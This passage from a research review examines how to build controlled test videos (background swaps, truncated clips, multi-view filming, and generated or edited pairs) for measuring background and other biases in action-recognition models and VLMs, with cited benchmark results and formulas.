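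The wording of the prompt also affects GPT-4o Mini's SBErr. Telling the model to consider only the person lowered its SBErr by 4.75 points. The best of 20 prompts written by another model lowered it by 9.85 points, though picking the best of 20 somewhat overstates the improvement.

### Objects that stay behind

HAT counts anything a person is holding as background. A person drinking coffee therefore loses the mug, while the new background may still contain objects used in the action originally filmed there. SBErr therefore measures the influence of both these objects and the setting.

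Held objects may matter a lot for recognizing actions. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered the people in Kinetics clips with grey boxes, which also hid many held objects, their network's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.7%. When Chung and colleagues erased only the people, another network's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 52.3%. The grey boxes look unnatural, which could explain part of the larger drop. *Learn2Augment* (2022), which recombines clips to make training data, moves objects along with the people because objects such as musical instruments are closely tied to particular actions.

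It also helps to check that people can still recognise the action after editing. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background* describes such a check for another set of videos with replaced backgrounds. Crowd workers judged whether the moving parts of a video showed a named action. This can catch videos ruined by editing, but agreeing with a suggested action is easier than naming it unaided.

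Models rank in much the same order on the artificial videos as on real ones. Chung and colleagues found a strong correlation between a network's SHAcc and its accuracy on Mimetics. Some of that correlation may reflect general ability, since better networks tend to do better on both.

### Why VLMs can rely less on backgrounds and still depend on them

On MIME, an aligned background photograph raised VLM scores by an average of 28 points. MIME included no classifiers or CLIP-type models for comparison, so this result is consistent with the finding that VLMs rely less on backgrounds than other models do. Even InternVL3-78B, the best model in the Action Swap test, chose the action that matched the background slightly more often than the one the person was performing.

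In the five-choice Action Swap test, the background's action is always one of the options, so a model that relies on the scenery has a specific wrong answer to choose. MIME's misaligned photographs, however, usually suggest an action that isn't among the options. Adding the background's action to the options for MIME's misaligned clips would make the two tests much easier to compare.

Models tested on MIME also had fewer cues apart from the background, because its videos show rendered bodies miming actions, while the Action Swap videos show filmed people doing real actions.

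### Cutting the end off a clip

Cutting the end off a clip changes what happens in it without leaving the visible edges that a pasted figure does. For *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took clips of actions with predictable endings, such as a long jump, and cut them before the ending. They then asked VLMs whether the ending, such as the landing, was in the video. The person, light and background are identical to those in the original clip up to the cut.

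The benchmark contains 11,306 clips and tests several other causes of imagined actions, such as a familiar object or scene. The ten open models tested had the most severe problem with inventing the missing ending. Models that recognised actions well often also accepted actions that were absent. Chen and colleagues asked each question in positive and negative forms because VLMs tend to answer "yes".

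The shortened clip differs from the original in length as well as content. Cutting the same amount from the beginning would show whether length affects the answers. But this kind of editing can only test whether a model notices that part of an action is missing. It can't move the camera or change the background.

### Filming the same action from two angles

In *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio (2016) filmed five actors running, walking, jumping, eating and drinking on a treadmill. They filmed every action from the front and the side against the same background. The same objects were present in every video, so seeing a cup gave no clue that someone was drinking. MIME avoids such clues by removing the objects.

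The team made the videos to study how quickly the brain recognises an action from different angles. Ten people watched 50 two-second clips while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. A simple classifier could identify the action from these recordings after about 250 milliseconds when trained and tested on the same view, and after about 230 milliseconds when trained on one view and tested on the other. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the brain recognises an action and allows for the viewing angle at the same stage. With still frames or point-light figures instead of full videos, recognition across views was weaker and came later.

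To get the side view, Isik and colleagues turned the treadmill and left the camera where it was. This kept the background the same, but each view required a new performance, and the lights fell on a different side of the body. Filming with two cameras at once has the opposite problem:

| How to get a side view | Same movement | Same background | Same light on the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the actor and film again | No | Yes | No |
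| Film with two cameras at once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Render from a second virtual camera | Yes | Yes, if added separately | Yes |

Older datasets have the same limitation. *Video Content Swapping Using GAN* (2021) describes KTH, in which a static camera filmed 25 people performing six actions, such as boxing and jogging, against plain backgrounds. They performed the actions outdoors, outdoors at different distances, outdoors in different clothes, and indoors. Because they performed the actions again when they changed clothes, comparing the two sets of clothes also means comparing two performances.

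### Why an actor can't repeat a movement exactly

A trained actor can hit the same marks with the same timing, but the movement still varies from take to take. The nerve signals that control muscles are slightly different each time, and many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles put the hand in the same place. Small differences at the start of a throw or jump also grow as the movement continues. A model may label two takes differently if they fall close to its boundary between two labels, even though they may look identical to a person.

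Filming each condition twice gives a baseline for the variation between takes, as a new random seed does in CRONOS. Suppose a model's label changes in 30% of pairs when the actor repeats the action in front of a new background, and in 22% when the background stays the same. Only the difference of eight percentage points is evidence that the background affects the label.

Random differences between takes should average out in a comparison of accuracy, but they make pairing less useful. By Kotawala's formula, a filmed test would need more than three times as many pairs if repeating the movement lowered the correlation between outcomes from 0.8 to 0.3. Some differences don't average out, such as the way a heavy coat changes how the wearer swings their arms. Fatigue and practice also change movement, but varying the order of the takes can balance these effects.

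With a green screen, the team can film one performance with several cameras and add the backgrounds later, so the background and the angle can change while the movement stays the same. This should work better than trying to replace backgrounds in REAL, because the stock footage had ordinary scenery behind the people. The light on the actor still won't match every background, as in MIME.

Changing only a person's skin tone requires rendering or editing. Filming seven actors with different skin tones would also change the faces, builds and movements, so it could not replace the comparison in Ctrl-A-Bias.

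### Privacy, permission and cost

Cho and colleagues cite the actors' privacy as one reason for not making a filmed version of MIME. An actor can agree to appear in a test set, but can't take the footage back after other researchers have copied it. Motion capture leaves out the face and reveals less, but it isn't completely anonymous. Lei and colleagues, for example, trained networks to identify basketball players from their skeletons. Filming objects avoids most of these concerns, and a ball's roll is easier to repeat than a human movement, so a filmed check like the one for CRONOS is simpler to arrange.

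Researchers who use found footage usually have no contact with the people in it. For MimeQA, Li and colleagues used only videos with a Creative Commons licence, which permits copying under certain conditions but doesn't show that everyone in the videos agreed to be studied. Mimetics provides web addresses and time intervals instead of video files. If someone deletes their video, it disappears from the dataset too, but later researchers have fewer clips to test their models on. *AViD Dataset* (2020) instead uses anonymised videos that researchers may store and share, partly because downloading clips from video sites often fails. Anonymising mime could remove evidence of what is being mimed, since performers use their faces as well as their bodies.

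Public footage can also end up in training data. Cho and colleagues raise this concern about REAL and Mimetics, and note that they can render new versions of MIME if the published videos are used in training. A filmed test set can be kept private, but then other researchers can't check the clips for mistakes.

How much filming is needed depends mostly on what has to change. A green screen lets researchers change the background without filming again, but every new person or outfit requires another performance. Each of MIME's 86 movements appears with three characters, so a filmed equivalent would need at least 258 usable performances, and the movements still wouldn't match from one performer to the next.

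A small filmed set could be most useful for checking a rendered one. A team could film consenting actors against a green screen while recording their movement in three dimensions, preferably without markers, which would change how the actors look. It could then render the same performances and put both versions on the same backgrounds. If a misaligned background lowered accuracy by 20 points in the rendered clips and 8 in the filmed ones, the rendering, including any errors in the recorded movement, would have exaggerated the effect by 12 points. Neither REAL nor Mimetics can be used to measure this, because their performances differ from MIME's.

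## Generated and edited video: whether a model can change one factor and nothing else

Rendered people look artificial, and real actors can't repeat a movement exactly. A video generator might avoid both problems, either by producing realistic footage from a text prompt or by changing one property of existing footage. Cho and colleagues tried text prompts as an alternative to rendering for MIME, prompting two paid services, Runway and OpenAI's Sora, and several versions of the open-weight model Hunyuan for videos of people miming.

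In three of the four examples of generated mime that Cho and colleagues published, the video generator added the object that should have been missing. Hunyuan gave a bow and arrow to a man whose hands should have been empty. Runway added fencing equipment that the prompt had ruled out. Sora put a keyboard on a desk that should have been empty, although the prompt never mentioned a keyboard. For the fourth example, a language model wrote a detailed prompt for fencing without equipment. Sora left the equipment out, but the person seemed to be dancing. They don't say how many videos they generated, so the failure rate is unknown.

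Even if the model had generated a convincing mime, it could not have changed the background alone. Each prompt produces a new performance, so asking for the same mime in a living room and then on a basketball court would also change the movement.

### Why an absent object is hard to request

Video generators learn from captioned videos. People who type almost always have a keyboard in front of them, so the word "typing" in a prompt makes a keyboard more likely to appear. Adding "no keyboard" may not prevent this, because captions rarely list what is missing from a scene and the prompt still contains the word "keyboard".

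Kang and Lin (2026), in *NEGATE*, trace the difficulty to the way a prompt steers generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it estimates the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{text}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon_0$), then exaggerates the difference by a factor $\gamma$. The prompt's push on the video is

$$\delta=\gamma(\epsilon_{\text{text}}-\epsilon_0)$$

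This pulls the video towards what the prompt describes, but nothing in it forbids an object. Kang and Lin's remedy is to calculate a second push, $a$, from the forbidden phrase alone. If $\delta$ goes too far in that direction, they subtract the excess:

$$\delta^*=\delta-\frac{\max(0,\;a\cdot\delta-b)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

The limit $b$ is loose at first, while the layout of the scene takes shape, and then tightens to zero.

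In an invented case with two directions, typing movements and keyboards, the prompt's push is $\delta=(4,3)$. If the forbidden phrase pushes only towards keyboards, with $a=(0,1)$ and $b=0$, the corrected push is $(4,0)$ and the typing is unaffected. But keyboards and typing hands usually appear together in training videos, so the forbidden phrase may push towards both, with $a=(1,2)$. The corrected push is then $(2,-1)$, which removes the keyboard and half of the typing. A similar overlap may explain why Sora's fencer lost both the sword and the fencing movements.

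Kang and Lin report that their method enforces such exclusions without reducing picture quality. One of their example prompts describes a person holding a phone but not using it, which is the opposite of a mime performing an action without the object.

Nobody appears to have repeated the MIME trials on the generators of late 2026, but at least one recent model has failed in the same way. In a comparison in *CoinVE-200K* (2026), Seedance 2.0 put red beans into a bowl that should have stayed empty. The makers of a competing editor chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

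### Do the two versions differ only as intended?

Băltărețu and colleagues rejected generated video for a different reason. For Ctrl-A-Bias, they needed seven versions of each clip that differed only in skin texture. They thought, without testing it, that diffusion models were unlikely to keep everything else the same, although they noted that Google's Veo 3 produced noticeably fewer glitches than earlier generators.

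Artefacts are a problem when they differ between versions of a video. If only the version with darker skin has a blurred hand, the vision model's label may change because of the hand rather than the skin colour.

In *VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters scored 5,049 video edits from 1 to 4 on three questions: whether the edit followed the instruction, how good it looked, and whether everything else stayed the same. On following the instruction, 41.2% of edits scored 1 and 28.1% scored 4. A controlled pair needs a 4 on both the first and third questions, so at most 28.1% of these edits could qualify. Failures can be hard to notice, because 78.6% of edits scored 3 or 4 for visual quality, and one common result was a clean-looking video without the requested change. Changing the camera angle was the hardest task, averaging 1.76 for following the instruction. The set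 mixes commercial and open-source systems, so the best editors probably do better than these averages.

*CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten editors on 626 instructions, each with about three changes. Wan2.7 scored 82% on questions about whether the changes had happened, but 57% when each change also had to look realistic. The paper describes a clear trade-off between making an edit and preserving the rest of the video. VACE, for example, preserved the original movement best but scored only 23% for making the changes, and an editor that changes very little will naturally preserve a lot. But the two closed editors, Wan2.7 and HappyHorse1.0, scored highest both for following instructions and for preserving the content of the scene, so better systems may avoid the trade-off.

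Video editing models get mediocre scores for changing backgrounds, the factor that matters most in tests of action recognition. On OpenVE-Bench, *Kiwi-Edit* (2026) reports a score of 2.67 for its own background changes and 2.62 for those of Runway Aleph, a commercial editor. The scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers both whether an edit follows the instruction and how well it preserves unedited regions (*VINCIE-NExT*, 2026).

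The hardest test so far is from November 2026. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCoVE*, asked seven editors to show what would happen if an object disappeared, a new one appeared or a property such as mass changed. Most of the 533 cases are simulations, so the correct result is known. For a single measured quantity $q$, such as the distance a ball rolls, the score is the share of the correct change that the editor reproduced:

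$$\frac{q_{\text{generated}}-q_{\text{source}}}{q_{\text{correct}}-q_{\text{source}}}$$

If a ball should roll 6 metres instead of 2 after the edit, but the generated ball rolls 2.5 metres, the score is the actual change divided by the correct change, $0.5/4=0.125$. MiniMax H3 had the highest average score, 0.134, and Seedance 2.5 averaged 0.126. An object that wrongly vanishes scores −1, which lowers the average, so some individual edits may still be good. Even so, a VLM judged only 12% of Seedance 2.5's videos to be both close to the requested change and physically plausible, the highest share of any editor.

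Yue and colleagues also scored the unedited source video. On three of four measures of visual similarity, it was closer to the correct result than any editor's output. A high similarity score therefore can't show that an edit worked.

PhyCoVE concludes that current editors change how a scene looks but rarely how it evolves. This weakness might almost be an advantage for a test of skin tone or background, because the experimenter wants the look to change and the movement to stay the same, but PhyCoVE doesn't test this with people. The objections of Cho and of Băltărețu still hold for edits that move the camera or alter what happens, but they are no longer a good reason to rule out editing surfaces and scenery. However, no current editor is reliable enough to use without checking each clip.

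### Ro-Bench: editing real footage by changing its caption

The best argument for editing is that it can start from real people in real places. An experimenter needs no character models or motion capture, and can change thousands of scenes with text instructions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-Bench*, used this approach to test VLMs:

1. They collected videos and captions from four public datasets and the internet, showing people, animals, landscapes and objects.
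2. They split each caption into the attributes of the object, its action, the background and the visual style.
3. A language model changed one or more of these parts. The new caption and the original video then went to an editing model.
4. The team compared several editors on factors such as camera motion and scene complexity, used the best three, and removed poor results by hand. This left about 2,100 videos with captions.
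5. GPT-4o wrote questions for them, and language models took the correct answers from the captions or built the answer options. The result was about 8,600 multiple-choice questions.

Eight VLMs averaged 70.3% on the original videos and 52.7% on the edited ones:

| Task | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions | 66.9% | 42.9% | 24.0 |
| Choosing a caption | 69.4% | 50.6% | 18.8 |
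| Recognising objects | 67.6% | 51.6% | 15.9 |
| Saying whether an object is present | 77.2% | 65.6% | 11.5 |

The drop ranged from 10.3 points for VideoChat2 to 26.6 for LLaVA-Next. Changes to objects caused larger drops than changes to the background or style.

Yang and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the models lack robustness, but failed edits would also lower the scores. If the new caption says that a dog is jumping but the edited video still shows it running, a model that correctly answers "running" is marked wrong. If models recognised the real content of edited videos as well as that of the originals, and were marked wrong on every failed edit, a failure rate of 36% would explain the whole drop in action recognition ($1-42.9/66.9$). The manual filtering should have removed most failed edits, but Yang and colleagues report neither the number removed nor people's accuracy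 on the edited videos.

Yang and colleagues also trained LLaVA-Next on 1,328 edited videos and the 332 originals. Its accuracy on edited test videos rose from 43.4% to 74.2%, while a version trained only on unedited videos reached 46.5%. (The 21.73% improvement in the paper's abstract is the amount by which the drop shrank, not the gain in accuracy.) The model trained on both kinds of video may partly have learned to cope with editing artefacts. But it also improved from 31.6% to 44.3% on MVBench, a separate benchmark, so artefacts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper reports no MVBench score for the version trained only on unedited videos, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the extra training alone.

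### DualityVidQA: one question with two correct answers

*Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) introduced DualityVidQA to check whether VLMs notice events that defy common sense, such as an object vanishing. Its test set contains 600 pairs of real and altered videos. The two videos in a pair share the same question and options but have different correct answers, so a model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer can get at most one right.

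The team altered videos in three ways. Ordinary image-processing software created simple visual faults by changing the colour or blurring part of the picture. To remove or replace an object, one program outlined it and VACE edited only that area. Several VLMs then voted on whether the edit had worked. To create events that break the laws of physics, an image editor altered a frame, VLMs checked it, and VACE generated the video between the original and altered frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions for about 2,000 pairs, and six people then filtered and corrected them to produce the final 600.

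| Model | Real video | Altered video | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 24.2% | 23.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.7% | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 95.8% | 62.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training | 95.8% | 80.1% | 76.8% |

DualityVidQA tests whether a model changes its answer when a video is altered, unlike Ctrl-A-Bias, where the answer should stay the same when the skin changes. A model fails DualityVidQA by not being sensitive enough to the alteration. The altered videos may also be harder for reasons unrelated to common sense, since only they were edited.

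Failed edits can easily get into the training data. After a first round of training, Huang and colleagues found that the questions the model always got wrong came mostly from edits that had made no meaningful change. They used the trained model to filter out about 30% of the samples. This was a sensible way to clean training data, but in a test set it would also remove valid questions that were just difficult.

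Training on altered videos alone lowered the share of pairs with both answers right from 52.8% to 13.1%, and training on real videos alone lowered it to 29.0%. Training on both raised it to 70.6%. A model trained only on altered videos probably learns to answer as if every clip contained something strange.

Producing the 135,168 edited videos took about 40,000 GPU hours, or about 18 GPU minutes per video. Rendering a clip for Ctrl-A-Bias took about 14 seconds, although on different hardware and after a lot of manual setup.

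### CounterVid: generating both clips of a pair

Comparing a filmed clip with an edited one mixes the intended change with the effects of editing. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating both clips. It starts with one frame from a real video, and a language model proposes several actions that could follow, such as tipping a bowl or leaving it alone. An image editor creates a final frame for each action, with up to four more attempts if the frame fails the language model's check. A video generator then fills in about three seconds between the first and final frames.

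The resulting clips start from the same picture but show different actions. MIME does the reverse, keeping the action and changing the scene. Poppi and colleagues used the clips to build about 26,000 training examples. Some contain one clip with a correct and an incorrect answer, while others contain one answer with a clip that fits it and a clip that doesn't.

Ten people checked 300 held-out samples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. They rated 12% of the videos poor or very poor. Of the 46 samples with a problem, 39 failed to show the intended action. None showed a change of scene, but the raters were judging the answers and the picture quality, not comparing the backgrounds of paired clips. When a sample contained two clips, they judged the answer only against the clip it was supposed to fit, so the check doesn't establish that the answer was wrong for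 the other clip.

Training on CounterVid raised InternVL3-9B's accuracy on the held-out questions from 53.8% to 74.0%. Training only on correct and incorrect answers, without contrasting two clips, gave 72.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on that contrast. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have used artefacts as a shortcut. Improvements on most outside benchmarks make this less likely to be the main reason for the gain, but they don't rule it out.

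### What to check before trusting an edited pair

An edited pair can replace a rendered one only if the requested change happened, everything else stayed the same, and the editor itself didn't affect the model's answer. The three studies checked these to different degrees:

| Study | Requested change happened | The rest stayed the same | Effect of the editor itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Manual filtering, without published counts | No separate measurement | No control |
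| Huang and colleagues | Votes by VLMs; people reviewed the test questions | Some edits limited to one area; no measurement | No control |
| Poppi and colleagues | Language model checked final frames; people checked 300 samples | Same first frame; language model checked final frames | Both clips generated, but their artefacts may differ |

People can check the first condition by naming the action or background without knowing what the editor was supposed to do. The second condition is harder to check. Wu and colleagues compare the paths of tracked points before and after editing, which can reveal a changed movement. Software that estimates joint positions could be used to compare people's movements in the same way, but Kister and colleagues found that such software makes larger errors on many poses when only the clothing pattern changes. An apparent change in movement may therefore be an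 error in the estimated joint positions.

To measure the effect of the editor itself, researchers can pass the original video $v$ through it without changing the factor under study. Call the result $E_0(v)$, and the version with the intended change $E_1(v)$. If $s$ is the model's accuracy, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$s(v)-s(E_1(v))=\big[s(v)-s(E_0(v))\big]+\big[s(E_0(v))-s(E_1(v))\big]$$

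Suppose a model's accuracy is 70% on the original videos, 62% after an editor processes them with no intended change, and 53% after the editor changes the background. The editing process accounts for eight points of the 17-point drop and the new background for nine. Comparing only the original and final videos would attribute all 17 points to the background, nearly doubling its apparent effect.

The neutral pass has to involve real work. An editor told to change nothing may return a near-perfect copy, which would hide the damage that it does when it redraws half the picture. Replacing one gym with another would be a better control for replacing a gym with a kitchen. The same-action swaps in HAT, the cut-and-paste toolkit for filmed clips, already work this way. (Yue and colleagues re-encoded their source videos as a baseline, but that tested their scoring method, not the editors.)

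Discarding failed edits can introduce a new bias. If edits to one skin tone fail more often on fast movements, the surviving clips for that skin tone will be slower and perhaps easier. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should discard every version of a movement when any version fails, but this can remove much of the dataset. With seven skin tones, one of them the original, each movement needs six edits. If each edit independently succeeds 90% of the time, only 53% of movements will have a complete set ($0.9^6$).

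### Using a scene description to guide a generator

A hybrid method keeps an explicit description of the scene and uses a generative model to draw the final picture. The description can be as simple as a sequence of outlines, which in *Motion Control for Enhanced Complex Action Video Generation* (2024) fixes the movement while the prompt changes the setting or the moving figure. An outline doesn't show an arm that passes in front of the chest, so the generator has to guess some of the movement. *Transforming Image Editors into Video Editors* (2026) supplies more information. An image editor changes several frames, and a video generator fills in the rest while following movement extracted from the original footage.

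A video generator has no separate setting for each object, so changing one object can affect others. For this reason, Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, first convert the scene into a text list of every object, with its category, appearance, position, depth and outline. A language model edits the list and predicts how it will change over time, an image editor alters the first frame, and a video generator produces the clip.

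The list makes the intended change explicit, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing else will change. When Shen and colleagues replaced a car with a motorcycle, the method produced three different clips. In one, the motorcycle followed the car's path, in another it sped out of the picture and came back, and in the third it leaned into sharp turns. They want this variety because they are exploring what might happen, but in a robustness test it would be a confound. Copying the car's original positions into every frame of the list would reduce the problem for vehicles, but the list has no joint angles, so it couldn't hold a person's movement constant in the same way.

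*VideoPhysEdit* (2026) reconstructs a physical scene from the video, so a user can edit an object's motion or properties such as its mass. It handles only rigid objects, so it would suit a rolling ball better than a person.

For human actions, a team could render a character from motion capture and use a generator to make the skin, hair and clothes look real. REMAG's neural rendering was an early version of this, though models trained on its output were less accurate than models trained on standard graphics. A current generator would probably produce a more convincing person, but the experimenter would lose exact control over fingers, folds in clothing, shadows and anything else the render doesn't specify. The generator might also put a basketball back in the hands of a character who is meant to be miming.

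Unlike in ordinary footage, the joint positions here are recorded, so researchers can measure how far the generated person departs from them. They could also generate each version several times with different random seeds, as in CRONOS, to see how many label changes the generator alone causes.

To test the background alone, a team can limit the generator's role further, using it only to create an empty gym and an empty kitchen. The team then places the same rendered or green-screen performance in front of each. As in MIME, the person's pixels stay identical, though the lighting on the person won't match both rooms.
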